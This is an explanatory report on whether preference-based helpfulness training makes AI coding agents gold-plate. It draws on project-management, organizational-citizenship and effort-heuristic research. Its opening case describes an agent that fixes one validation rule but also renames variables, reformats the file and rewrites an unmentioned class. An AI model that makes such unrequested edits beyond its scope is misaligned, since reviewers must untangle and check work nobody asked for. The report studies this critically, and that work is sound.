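# Does helpfulness training produce gold-plating in AI assistants?

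## What is gold-plating, and how are AI assistants trained to be helpful?

Gold-plating is a project management term for work that nobody requested and that costs the client more than it gives. Coding agents, AI assistants that read and edit files and run commands to carry out a programming task, now produce what looks like very similar work. Contieri (2026), in *AI Coding Tip 042*, describes a familiar case. A user asks an agent to correct one validation rule, the code that decides whether an input is acceptable. The agent corrects it but also renames three variables, reformats the file, changes two unrelated rules and rewrites a class (a self-contained unit of the program) that the user never mentioned. The tests pass, so the user sends the whole patch (the set of changes to the program's files) to a colleague for review.

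The colleague now has to find one intended change among many. If the rewritten class has a defect, there is no specification or test to check it against, and anyone who reverts the validation fix will also revert the other changes. Contieri calls this a common mistake but does not count how often it happens, so the case is only an illustration. The extras may also have some value, since clearer names help the next reader and perhaps the class did need rewriting. Whether the agent has gold-plated depends on what the request covered and what the additions were worth to the requester.

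### What counts as gold-plating

The scope of a request is what it covers. *Top five causes of scope creep ... and what to do about them* (Larson and Larson, 2009) defines scope as the extent of what a project will produce and the work needed to produce it. On a large project, a sponsor approves a document that sets out the scope. A one-line instruction to a coding agent has no such document, so its scope has to include what the words plainly imply as well as what they state.

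OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, contains a small worked example of where that line runs. A developer wants type annotations, labels for the kind of data each variable holds, on a short function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function probably has a bug: it starts its search from 0, so for a list of positive numbers it returns 0. The answer OpenAI approves adds the labels and changes 0 to 0.0, because the label would otherwise not match the value. It leaves the bug alone. OpenAI marks an answer that also repairs the bug as a violation when the developer has asked for the modified code and nothing else; in a chat, the model should leave the code as it is and mention the suspected bug in a note. (The example dates from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update in August 2026 whose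 main changes lie elsewhere.)

The change to 0.0 is ordinary thoroughness. The developer did not spell it out, but the request makes no sense without it. Correcting the validation rule also implies updating an old test that checks for the wrong behaviour, but not renaming variables. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models, says requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed. The constitution also says that a model that notices another bug while fixing one should point it out but not necessarily fix it, which is much the same as OpenAI's position.

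Scope creep also makes a project outgrow its plan, and writers on project management disagree about how the two terms relate. Larson and Larson apply "scope creep" to any unauthorised addition and list gold-plating as one cause. Coursera's *What Is Scope Creep* separates the terms by who starts the change. A team that adjusts to a client's new requests has scope creep, while a team that adds its own features to over-deliver is gold-plating. Coursera's distinction suits AI assistants better, since a question about training concerns what the assistant adds unprompted. Contieri's post illustrates both. In one series of prompts, given as a bad example, the user asks for a fix to the discount validation, later tells the agent to clean up whatever looks messy, then wants another component refactored and a different validator changed. The final patch will sprawl because of the user's requests.

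Users sometimes request useless work. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes agents that keep refactoring code, which means restructuring it without changing what it does, each time the user repeats the request, even when the code no longer warrants any change. A more assertive engineer would have told the user that the code was fine. Because the user asked for the work, however, it falls outside the definition of gold-plating.

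Wordiness is also different from gold-plating. An assistant that uses five sentences where one would do has added words but no extra work, so the user gets the same answer but takes longer to read it. Wordiness gradually becomes gold-plating when the response includes things the user did not ask for, such as a comparison table or a plan for next steps. The two are easy to confuse in measurement because both increase the word count.

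An addition is gold-plating if the requester didn't ask for it and its drawbacks for them outweigh its benefits. The drawbacks include the time that the requester, or a colleague acting for them, spends reading and checking the addition, and the risk that it breaks something. They also include added expense, since customers often pay for a model's output by length.

The definition used here counts unrequested work as gold-plating only if it is wasteful, whereas project managers and OpenAI usually focus on who has the authority to decide. Larson and Larson object to gold-plating because the wrong person made the decision, whether or not the new feature adds value. OpenAI wants an agent to stay within its agreed scope and ask before going beyond it, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. Such rules are sensible for software that can delete files. But under the definition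 used here, an unrequested test that catches a real bug next month is not gold-plating, because it is not wasteful. In the validation example, the renamed variables probably are wasteful, because the reviewer has to check every one of them for a small gain in clarity. The rewritten class may or may not be, and the size of the patch is not enough to tell.

### How preference-based training works

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model mostly continues documents rather than answering questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training,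 names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops. Lambert calls this answer concise, and it is compared with the first, but it still includes dates that nobody requested.

Preference-based training, one of those later stages, trains a model towards outputs that people, or models used in their place, choose when comparing alternatives. The classic version, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, starts from a model that can already follow instructions.

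The developers first have the model produce two or more outputs for the same prompt. Suppose patch A corrects the validation rule and tidies the file, while patch B only corrects the rule. A rater compares them and picks one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating such choices as ground truth, because raters work under instructions and time pressure, reasonable people may disagree, and a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

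The developers then use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any output a single number as its score. It is usually a language model itself, with a final layer that produces a score in place of the next word. The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a logistic function of the difference between two scores that *RENEW* (2026) traces to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952:

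P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs. If the tidied patch scores 2 and the bare fix scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a rater chooses the tidied patch is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same figure, because only the difference matters. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example, it is about 0.31 if the rater picks the tidied patch and about 1.31 if the rater picks the bare fix. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty across all comparisons.

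This procedure does not record why a rater chose one response over another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the score as standing for whatever aspects of a response the rater used. If one rater picked patch A because its names were easier to read and another picked it because it seemed to have taken more effort, their entries in the data would be identical.

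In the last step, the assistant produces outputs for many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Lambert explains that this feedback applies to a response as a whole, whereas training on demonstrations works word by word. A patch with a correct fix and a needless rewrite therefore gets a single score, and the algorithm can only indirectly determine how much each part contributed to it. Because the score is at best a proxy for what users want, developers also restrain the process, typically by penalising the assistant for drifting too far from its starting point. How much training can magnify a slight preference among raters despite such restraints is an empirical question.

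One variant, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the assistant directly from the pairs of outputs, without a separate reward model. In another, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes, some newer reward models write a critique of the response before they score it. Both variants still depend on somebody's judgement of which output is better.

Preference-based training is only one part of what makes a current assistant helpful. Developers also train models on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers to imitate, and on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass a set of tests. Lambert describes training on checkable tasks as the area where methods are now moving fastest. Developers use written principles as well. Anthropic gives its constitution a crucial role in training, and OpenAI trains its models to follow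 the Model Spec, though it acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully do so.

These parts of training may affect gold-plating differently. Under both companies' principles, the assistant should leave unrelated code alone. A patch that passes the test suite gets full marks whether it changed three lines or fifty. Raters may favor extras or dislike them. When a trained assistant rewrites a class that nobody mentioned, we can't tell from the rewrite which part of its training, if any, is responsible.

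### The four links in the causal claim

The idea that helpfulness training produces gold-plating rests on four claims, and each needs evidence of its own:

1. Assistants do unrequested work.
2. Evaluators prefer outputs that contain it.
3. Training amplifies that preference.
4. The work costs users more than it is worth.

To show that assistants do unrequested work, a study has to compare their output with the request, and the size of the output is a poor substitute. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined successful patches from 18 models on a benchmark of 500 Python tasks. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. For the code itself, they removed each block of changes in turn, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as needed if the tests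 then failed. This is much better than counting lines, but a block that no test depends on may still be what the user wanted, so they treat their count of unneeded blocks as an upper bound on the true excess. The most direct evidence would come from matching every changed block to a numbered requirement and flagging whatever is left over, as Contieri recommends to reviewers.

A preference for extras is hard to isolate because longer outputs tend to differ from shorter ones in accuracy and formatting as well as in how much they do. Lambert also names length bias, a preference for longer outputs even when the added text makes them no better, as a known hazard of this kind of training. The cleanest test would show raters the same correct fix with and without extra tidying, and run the same pairs through reward models. The choice of raters would matter, because someone paid to judge two patches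 in a few minutes may choose differently from the engineer who has to maintain the code.

To show that preference-based training amplifies gold-plating, a study has to compare versions of one model, either the model before and after that training or two copies trained on different preferences with everything else held constant. Comparing different companies' assistants isn't enough, because they also differ in their training data, their other stages of training and often their harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and controls when it must ask the user. Extras would also have to be more common after training than before, and the increase would have to depend on what the raters preferred.

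Raters' choices cannot establish whether the extra work is worthwhile, because the reliability of those choices is itself in question. Answering that requires measuring what happens after delivery, such as review time, later defects, and how often people discard the additions, and weighing the results against any benefit. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger changes took longer to review and the size of a change predicted defects. However, those findings concern size, and a change may be large because the task was large. A timed trial in which reviewers handled the validation fix with and without its extras would give more direct evidence, if someone also followed the code long enough to see whether the rewritten class ever saved any work.

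## What does gold-plating cost in projects, and why do people do it?

Gold-plating was a known risk in software projects decades before coding agents existed. Boehm (1991), in *Software Risk Management*, ranked it fifth among the ten main sources of risk, below staff shortages, unrealistic schedules and budgets, building the wrong functions and building the wrong user interface. Boehm recommended ranking risks by exposure, the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause. Boehm calculated exposures for a satellite experiment but gave no probability or loss for gold-plating. Its ranking is based on the judgement of "several experienced project managers".

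Boehm's remedies are striking out requirements that are hard to justify, building a prototype, comparing costs with benefits, and designing to a fixed budget. These mostly apply while the plan can still change, and do less to stop a programmer from adding something while coding. McConnell (1996), in *Classic Mistakes Enumerated*, lists the two problems separately. In requirements gold-plating, a project starts with more requirements than it needs. In developer gold-plating, programmers eager to try a new technology, or to copy a feature they admired elsewhere, build it whether or not the product needs it.

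Only some of this is gold-plating under the definition used here. *Software Development's Classic Mistakes 2008* (2010), a white paper from Construx, the consultancy McConnell headed, traces some excessive requirements to end users who want a "system to end all systems". Because those users requested the work, it isn't gold-plating, however wasteful it is. A coding agent that rewrites a class nobody mentioned is much closer to developer gold-plating.

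### Where the costs fall

An unneeded feature takes time to design, write, test and document, and someone then has to support it for as long as the software stays in use. Most of the evidence on how much this matters is opinion. In 2007, Construx asked 558 software practitioners how often they had seen each of 42 common mistakes and how much harm each one did. Of those surveyed, 44% said requirements gold-plating happened at least half the time, and 35% said the same of developer gold-plating. The practitioners considered requirements gold-plating more harmful, with 56% rating its consequences serious or catastrophic, compared with 41% for developer gold-plating. Only two of the 42 mistakes were rated that harmful by a smaller share than developer gold-plating. By comparison, 70% said skimping on quality assurance was common, and 72% rated its consequences serious or catastrophic.

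These practitioners came from Construx's mailing list, its discussion forum and McConnell's blog, so many probably already knew McConnell's views. Most were developers, technical leads or architects, and Construx did not seek out their clients. Construx also defined harm as damage to a team's ability to deliver on time, within budget, and with the expected features and quality. A feature that confuses users or makes the program harder to change five years later could do considerable damage without affecting the answers much.

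Researchers have listed those later problems more often than they have measured them. *Over-Requirement in Software Development* (Shmueli, Fink and Pliskin, 2012) lists eleven kinds of damage from earlier publications, including late launches, more defects, costly maintenance and the loss of an entire company, but does not quantify any of them. Six of the eleven entries cite Coman and Ronen, who are the only source for the claims that unneeded features crowd out essential ones and can ruin a company.

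*Developing Software Beyond Customer Needs and Plans* (Bianchi, Marzi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2005 laboratory study by Thompson, Hamilton and Rust in which students chose between digital media players. The students preferred players with many features, even when the extra features would make the players harder to use. If that holds more widely, a supplier who adds features may please customers when they buy the product but make it harder for them to use later.

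Some extra work is worth doing. In Coding Horror's *Gold Plating*, the programmer Jeff Atwood points out that refactoring takes project time and changes nothing users can see, yet code becomes unmaintainable without it. He also thinks that programmers who care too little are far more common than those who gold-plate. Bianchi and colleagues add that spare capacity and optional features can prevent an expensive redesign if the market or the technology shifts. A team often can't know at delivery whether its extra work will prove useful or was a waste of time, and a survey about missed deadlines won't show which.

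### The figure for unused features

Writers on software often repeat that users rarely or never touch 64% of a product's features. Jim Johnson, chairman of the Standish Group, a firm that publishes statistics on software projects, presented the data at a conference in Sardinia in 2002. Fowler (2002), in *The XP 2002 Conference*, reported that in Johnson's data people never used 45% of features and used only 20% often or always. Johnson also quoted a DuPont study in which only 25% of a system's features were needed. Fowler took the numbers to suggest that most projects should be about a quarter of their current size.

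People then began to treat the Standish figure as a fact about software in general. Rosado (2009), in *Agile and the Fine Art of Gathering Application Requirements*, argued that large organisations' systems are bloated by applying the figure to the average system they use. Mountain Goat Software's *Are 64% of Features Really Rarely or Never Used?* reports, with confirmation from the Standish Group, that the figure came from only four applications, at four companies, all built for internal use. That sample is too small to support a percentage for the whole industry, though it might illustrate a problem.

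A later figure, from Pendo's *Feature Adoption Report* (2020), has a broader basis. The report puts the share of rarely or never used features at 80%, using anonymised records of how people use software products. Pendo sells tools for tracking that use, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Even a reliable count would not measure gold-plating. Microsoft's *The Usage Fallacy* notes that people might ignore a worthwhile feature because they don't know it exists, find it difficult to use, or need it only in limited circumstances. A command that restores deleted files may go unused for years and then justify its cost in a single use. The count also includes features that the client explicitly requested. Another common estimate, that at least 30% of developed features are unnecessary, comes from Coman and Ronen. Shmueli and colleagues repeat it in several papers without explaining how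 it was derived.

### Why developers value features that nobody needs

Ofira Shmueli, Nava Pliskin and Lior Fink, of Ben-Gurion University, ran a series of experiments on why software projects keep unneeded features. They call the problem over-requirement, meaning that software goes beyond what the customer or market needs, and treat gold-plating as another name for it. Their main idea, taken from behavioural economics, is that people tend to overvalue things they have made themselves. This is called the IKEA effect, after the furniture that customers assemble at home.

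In the 2012 experiment, 212 engineering students read about a planned system for remote banking and rated the importance of 16 features from 1 to 100. Each student then wrote a specification for the same feature, which the researchers had chosen because it was nice to have but unnecessary, and rated it again. The feature's average rating rose from 70.77 to 78.11. Students had either 10 or 30 minutes, and either brief or detailed instructions. Neither time nor instructions had an effect alone, but extra time went with a larger rise when the instructions were brief and a smaller one when they were detailed. Shmueli and colleagues had predicted this because they thought attachment grows when a task is demanding but manageable.

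The rise of about seven points is weak evidence for attachment, because every student specified the feature. Without a comparison group that worked on something else, the rise could reflect pride of authorship, or it could come from thinking about the feature for longer and finding uses for it. The students also rated this supposedly unnecessary feature at about 71 out of 100 before they began. *Explaining over-requirement in software development projects* (2015), a journal article by the same researchers, reports ownership and self-design effects among more than 200 participants, but its task and numbers are so similar that it may not be independent confirmation.

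In *The Dark Side of Emotional Involvement in Software Development*, Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2016) asked 84 students to rank nine features of a banking system. Each student then did three short tasks: take responsibility for a feature, specify it, and put scrambled lines of its code in order. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned the student either an itemised expense report, which they had chosen as unneeded, or, for comparison, a display of the account balance. The students then learned that management wanted to cut the project, and ranked the nine features again.

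Among students who had worked on the expense report at least once, it rose from seventh place at the start to fourth at the end. The average ranks were close together, so an average gain of less than one place was enough to move it up three. The gain was 0.75 places among students who were responsible for the report, 0.88 among those who specified it and 0.66 among those who assembled its code, and all three gains were statistically significant.

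However, the expense report also rose by 0.47, 0.35 and 0.57 places among students who did the same tasks for the balance display. Those rises weren't significant, but a task's effect is the gap between the two groups, which is only 0.09 places for assembling code. Shmueli and colleagues tested the change within each group instead of the gap. They also compared the report with the other eight features, which fell slightly on average, but in a ranking one feature can't rise unless others fall. Many students in each comparison group had worked on the expense report in another task, though, which would narrow the gap. The ten who never worked on it moved it down by 0.3 places. Attachment probably has some effect here, most clearly from specifying a feature, but both the effect and the groups were small.

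### Why a project takes on too much

Attachment can explain why people keep a feature they have worked on. *The Planning Fallacy as an Explanation for Over-Requirement in Software Development* (Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink, 2013) examines an earlier stage, when a team decides what to include. The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks overran.

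The researchers gave 75 students a list of 16 features for software that would make a robot build towers out of blocks. Two course instructors had independently judged five of the features unnecessary. The researchers asked half of the students to imagine they were the project's developers and the other half to imagine they were consultants to it. Half of each group also saw how long similar features had taken in the past, a total of 43.5 hours. All the students estimated the time for every feature, then learned that the project would last 18 hours and chose which features to include.

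| Role and information | Average estimate for all 16 features | Unneeded features included, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Developers without past times | 17.7 hours | 3.61 |
| Consultants without past times | 17.8 hours | 1.53 |
| Developers with past times | 25.4 hours | 2.37 |
| Consultants with past times | 31.0 hours | 1.11 |

Students who saw the past times gave longer estimates and chose fewer unneeded features. Across all the students, those who gave lower estimates tended to choose more unneeded features (correlation −0.398). This is because a student who thinks the entire list will take less than 18 hours has no reason to cut anything.

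But optimism about time cannot explain the difference between developers and consultants. When neither group was given past times, their estimates were almost identical, yet the developers included more than twice as many unneeded features. Shmueli and colleagues suggest that the developers already felt some ownership of the features, although they had built nothing and had only read that they were on the development team. People asked to imagine building a product may also think more about what it could do.

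All these experiments used students, most of whom had little or no experience of professional software development, though most participants in the 2016 study had part-time jobs in industry. The sessions lasted an hour or less. The students gave ratings, rankings and plans, but never had to pay for an extra feature, maintain it or explain a delay to a client. Nobody built the robot software, so the students' estimates were low only in comparison with the past times the researchers supplied. A professional team might be just as attached to its ideas, but it would have a budget and a manager who could reject them.

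### What working developers say

Bianchi and colleagues surveyed software developers in ten online communities. They received 479 questionnaires, a response rate of 7.5%, and analysed the 307 complete ones. They distinguished work beyond customers' needs from changes beyond the original plan. Within the first category, the answers showed a further split between developers who favoured adding extra features and those who favoured very broad software that would suit as many users as possible.

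Developers who felt strongly attached to their creations were more likely to favour going beyond customers' needs, both with extra features (a coefficient of 0.39) and with broad software (0.31). The coefficients estimate the strength of each link after allowing for other traits. Attachment had no detectable link with changes to the plan. Extra features also appealed somewhat more to intuitive decision-makers (0.15), while broad software appealed more to those who described their decisions as careful and logical (0.26). The last result suggests that some excess is a deliberate strategy to reach more customers.

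Reliance on past experience was associated with more work beyond customers' needs (0.45 for extra features and 0.32 for broad software) and with fewer changes to the plan (−0.18). The survey asked whether developers tended to repeat earlier practices, and those who do may well repeat unneeded work too. In the 2013 experiment, information about the past reduced the number of unneeded features, but the students saw specific completion times.

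The survey measured attitudes, not what anyone built. A developer could agree with one item, that nice-to-have features are a good way to attract new users, and still deliver exactly what the client ordered. The simple correlations that Bianchi and colleagues report are also far weaker than the coefficients from their statistical model (the correlation between attachment and extra features is about 0.02), so the results depend heavily on that model.

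### Which causes could apply to an AI assistant

Attachment to one's own work is the most studied of these causes, and it has no obvious counterpart in preference-based training. The raters who compare two patches wrote neither of them, and the reward model's score does not depend on the assistant's effort. Career motives don't carry over well either. Bianchi and colleagues list professional pride, the wish to impress peers, and employers who reward technical brilliance among the causes earlier writers have proposed. McConnell's curious programmer wants to try a new technology. Training has no equivalent of a promotion or a more impressive CV, although an assistant could still imitate code that people wrote for such reasons.

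Underestimating the work applies more loosely to coding agents. The students included more when they thought they had time for it, and a coding agent can produce fifty extra lines in seconds, though someone else has to review them. Being able to produce extra work quickly makes gold-plating easier for any agent, however its developers trained it.

A mistaken belief that the client will be pleased is a better candidate. Human developers may add a feature because they expect customers to like it, and the media-player study suggests that they are often right at the moment of purchase. A rater choosing between two patches is much like a buyer choosing between two players, since neither has yet had to live with the choice. If raters favour the fuller patch, training may lead the assistant to supply extras to users who want only the fix.

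The other possible cause is that a client who cannot easily judge the result may take visible effort as a sign of quality. A hurried rater may do the same. None of these experiments tested either cause directly. In the 2013 study, the researchers asked a separate group of ten students whether each feature on the robot list was essential and whether it was unnecessary. On average, seven of the ten recognised each unneeded feature as unnecessary. Students from the same course who planned the project as developers, without past times, still included more than three of the five unneeded features. People may therefore be able to spot needless work when asked about each part, but a rater who only has to pick the better of two patches isn't asked about each part.

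## When does extra effort at work do harm, and why is it still rewarded?

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied employees who do more than their jobs require. They call this organizational citizenship behaviour, a term from Dennis Organ and colleagues. In 1988 Organ defined it as voluntary behaviour that the formal reward system does not directly or explicitly recognise, and that on the whole helps an organisation work well. In 1997 he changed the definition to performance that supports the social and psychological setting in which people do their main tasks. Podsakoff, Whiting and colleagues (2009), in *Individual- and Organizational-Level Consequences of Organizational Citizenship Behaviors*, prefer the newer definition, partly because the older one is hard to reconcile with the possibility that employers reward such behaviour.

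*The Bright Side of Being Prosocial at Work, and the Dark Side* (Bolino and Grant, 2016) counts helping colleagues, putting up with inconvenience, obeying rules when nobody is looking, volunteering for extra assignments and suggesting improvements as citizenship at work. Only some of this is unrequested. The paper cites research in which between 75% and 90% of helping at work followed a request. A coding agent that rewrites a class nobody mentioned is most like an employee who takes on an extra assignment unprompted, which researchers call individual initiative. Findings about citizenship therefore apply to gold-plating only by analogy, and the analogy is closest for findings about initiative.

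### What organisations gain from it

Podsakoff and colleagues pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis, with data on individuals from 168 samples and 51,235 people. After correction for measurement error, managers' ratings of overall job performance had a correlation of 0.60 with citizenship and 0.52 with task performance, meaning how well people did their main work. So the ratings were at least as strongly related to extra effort as to the main work.

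Some of that link probably comes from managers' general impressions, since a manager who likes an employee may give high marks for everything. When the same person rated both an employee's citizenship and overall performance, the correlation was 0.62, but it fell to 0.32 when the two ratings came from different people. The correlation for task performance fell less, from 0.57 to 0.40.

Podsakoff and colleagues concluded that citizenship explains at least as much of managers' evaluations as task performance does, whoever supplies the ratings. That is a generous reading of the results from separate raters. In a statistical model that included both, task performance had the largest weight (0.33), followed by citizenship that benefits the organisation (0.25) and citizenship that benefits individual colleagues (0.09). Even so, managers clearly give some weight to extra effort.

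Citizenship had a correlation of 0.77 with the rewards that managers recommended, but only 0.26 with the rewards that employees received. Managers can easily recommend a reward, but budgets and pay scales may limit what employees get.

Managers may also be right to value extra effort. Across 33 samples of work units such as teams and branches, units with more citizenship performed better (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation was lower, but still substantial, when researchers used objective measures of performance (0.37). Units with more citizenship also had somewhat more satisfied customers (0.23) and lost fewer staff (−0.22). They had lower costs too (−0.52), but that figure comes from only 54 units. The correlation with profit (0.15) could be zero. *Organizational citizenship behavior and performance* (2009), a separate meta-analysis of 38 samples of groups, found an overall correlation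 with performance of 0.29.

Citizenship may make units perform better, or people in successful units may remember one another as more helpful. Podsakoff and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups told they had performed well rated themselves higher on citizenship, although the feedback was unrelated to their real performance. Studies that measured citizenship first and performance later avoid this problem, and they found a stronger link (0.56) than studies that measured both at once (0.37). Only five studies measured performance later, and a unit that was already doing well could still score highly on both measures. Even so, these studies make it more likely that extra effort helps on average.

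There are exceptions to the average. In a 1994 study of 116 insurance agencies, Podsakoff and MacKenzie found lower sales at agencies whose sales agents helped one another more. Later research that Bolino and Grant review suggests one reason. Helping is more likely to backfire when people's tasks do not depend on each other, since a colleague who could have managed alone gains little from the time a coworker spends helping.

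### Overload and stress

Bolino and Grant sort the harms of well-meant behaviour at work into exhaustion, inefficiency, injustice, ethical violations and exploitation. Injustice can arise when an employee who feels sorry for one customer gives them a discount that other customers don't get. Exhaustion and inefficiency are more related to how much extra work people take on.

*The personal costs of citizenship behavior* (Bolino and Turnley, 2005), the best-known study of exhaustion, covered 98 couples. One partner rated how much initiative the other showed at work. Employees rated higher had more role overload (too much to do in the time available), more job stress and more conflict between work and family. The link between initiative and work-family conflict was stronger among women.

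Because partners rated initiative, the results don't depend entirely on employees' views of themselves. But a partner mostly sees the work that comes home, so someone who answers messages all evening may seem to show a lot of initiative. The study also can't show which came first. *Within-Person Approaches to the Study of Organizational Citizenship Behaviors* (Scott, Matta and Koopman, 2018) reviews studies that followed the same employees from day to day, several of which suggest that pressure can lead to extra effort. In one, 172 civil servants answered surveys in the morning and afternoon for three days. Those under time pressure were more likely to take charge of improving how the work was done, perhaps to relieve the pressure. In another study of 199 people, those who felt exhausted helped their colleagues more.

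*The costs of exhibiting organizational citizenship behaviour* (2016) reports a study that surveyed customer-contact centre staff at different times. Only one kind of citizenship behaviour, conscientiousness, was associated with greater emotional exhaustion and family conflict. Both associations were stronger among employees who also did their main job well. This fits the idea that the total load causes the harm, since these employees were trying to meet a high standard in both parts of their work.

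Extra effort can also improve the mood of the person who makes it. Scott and colleagues describe a study of 68 managers and professionals whose mood improved after they helped someone. Bolino and Grant cite another study in which being helpful improved employees' mood but left them feeling that they were falling behind on their own goals.

### Time taken from the main task

Employees who spend time on a colleague's problems have less time for their own work. In *The potential paradox of organizational citizenship behavior*, Bergeron (2007) theorised that, because most reward systems favour task performance, this trade-off means people who help their organisation may unintentionally damage their own careers.

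In *Organizational Citizenship Behavior and Career Outcomes*, Bergeron, Shipp and colleagues (2013) tested the theory in the field. They expected the trade-off to appear in organisations that judge staff by results. According to Bolino and Grant's summary, employees who spent more time on citizenship had less time for their main tasks, received smaller pay rises and were promoted more slowly.

The kind of extra effort matters too. Bergeron, Ostroff and colleagues (2014), in *The dual effects of organizational citizenship behavior*, surveyed 622 academics at research universities. Service to their own university was associated with lower research productivity and worse career outcomes, while service to their profession was associated with better ones. The survey can't rule out that productive researchers receive more invitations to serve their profession, or that less productive ones end up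 with more committee work.

These results are compatible with the meta-analysis, in which people who did more for colleagues or the organisation also tended to do their main work better (correlations of 0.47 and 0.54). A capable, energetic employee may do more of everything than a less capable one, and still have done the main job better with fewer extras. Comparing employees with each other can hide this trade-off. Several studies that Bolino and Grant cite found a curved relationship, in which task performance suffered at high levels of extra effort, especially among people who manage their time badly.

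Whether organisations reward extra effort also seems to depend on how they judge it. Bergeron's argument applies where pay depends on results, so that an employee who neglects the main task for extras should lose out. Podsakoff and colleagues found that extra effort was most strongly linked to managers' ratings and recommendations, which rest on a general opinion of the employee. Gold-plating should therefore be rewarded most where people judge work by their impression of it, without measuring what it achieved.

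### Helping as a way to look good

If extra effort improves a manager's opinion of an employee, some employees will make the effort for that reason. Mark Bolino argued in 1999 that citizenship can be a form of impression management, an attempt to control how others see you. An employee thinking about appearances can't give the task full attention, so the effort may earn a good rating while making the work worse.

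Podsakoff and colleagues tested this argument against their data. They reasoned that if Bolino were right, citizenship might go with better evaluations but worse task performance, and with no gain or even a loss for the organisation. They found that it went with better evaluations, better task performance and better results for the organisation, and concluded that self-serving motives do not outweigh the general benefits.

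That answers the claim that such motives spoil citizenship as a whole, but we can't tell from averages how often people help for show or what happens when they do. The figures don't separate employees who stayed late to finish something useful from those who stayed only so the manager would see them. According to a summary of her article on the website Social Science Space, Sara Banki argues that citizenship improves a group's performance and cohesion only when people act selflessly, and may reduce both when they don't. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because fixing a fault can help the group even when someone does it to impress the boss.

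A desire for recognition is more likely to do harm by directing help to the wrong people. Bolino and Grant describe research in which employees sought status by helping experts and star performers, the colleagues who needed it least. These employees may have worked hard and competently, but the group would have gained more if the same effort had gone to someone who was struggling.

### When optional effort becomes expected

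Extra effort becomes harder to call optional once managers reward it. If everyone in an office answers email at night, doing so no longer impresses anyone, but an employee who stops may look uncommitted. Everyone then does more work to keep the same standing.

Bolino and Grant cite several studies and conclude that extra effort is especially draining when employees feel pressured or obliged to help. Some employees develop what Bolino and colleagues call citizenship fatigue. They feel worn out and on edge, blame this on going beyond their duties, and may cut back later. Fatigue is more likely when the organisation gives employees little support, and less likely when they get on well with their teammates.

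This research supports the idea that pressure makes extra effort more harmful. It gives less support to the full cycle in which rewards raise expectations, which then force people to do still more. Bolino and Grant note that researchers have more theories about how norms of helping arise in groups than studies that directly observe this. Most of the direct evidence comes from laboratory games, where one person who contributes consistently can lead others to contribute more, and that may be a good thing.

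Bolino's 2026 talk *Understanding the "Dark Side" of Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, which follows more than 25 years of research on the harms, adds regret and moral licensing to the list. In moral licensing, people who have done something good feel entitled to behave badly afterwards. Bolino still accepts that supervisors usually think better of employees who do extra, and that organisations benefit from them.

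### Why evaluators reward effort they can see

Managers might favour extra effort simply because it is useful. Researchers can test whether effort itself sways people by keeping the product the same and changing only what they tell people about the work behind it.

In 2004, Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt ran experiments with a poem, paintings, and arms and armour. They proposed that people use effort as a rule of thumb for quality, which they called the effort heuristic. The idea is plausible because quality is often hard to judge and good work often takes time.

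FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiments, by Ziano and colleagues in 2023. They reproduced the finding about paintings. Their first attempt to reproduce the finding about the poem failed, and a revised second attempt gave mixed results.

Whether people reward effort also depends on what they believe produces good work. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. Whether participants then treated effort as a sign of quality depended on which idea they had in mind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, used 20 drawings from a test of everyday creativity and report an "effort-derogation effect", in which effort counts against the product. Someone who laboured over a simple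 sketch may seem to lack ability. Similarly, a programmer who admires short solutions might well mark down a long one.

Chinander and Schweitzer (2003), in *The input bias*, studied a closely related error in more ordinary settings. They define the input bias as the misuse of information about what went into a product, such as time or money, when judging its quality. In their first study, 83 people watched recordings of two talks, one on electronic ink and one on optical switches. Before each talk, they read that the speaker had prepared for either 37 minutes or 8 hours and 34 minutes. In the third study, 63 other people watched only the electronic ink talk and learned the preparation time afterwards.

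The other two studies were taste tests. People compared two samples of fudge, or two flavours of iced tea, after reading that one was made with very expensive machinery and the other with inexpensive machinery. For the tea, Chinander and Schweitzer also varied the quality, giving some people two sweetened teas and others two teas with added salt and lime juice.

| What people judged | Average score when its time or cost was high | Average score when it was low |
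|---|---|---|
| Talk on electronic ink, time given before (out of 10) | 7.11 | 5.86 |
| Talk on optical switches, time given before (out of 10) | 7.38 | 6.62 |
| Talk on electronic ink, time given after (out of 10) | 7.65 | 6.21 |
| Second fudge against the first (1 to 7, higher favours the second) | 5.00 | 3.43 |
| Second tea against the first, both pleasant (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 3.48 |
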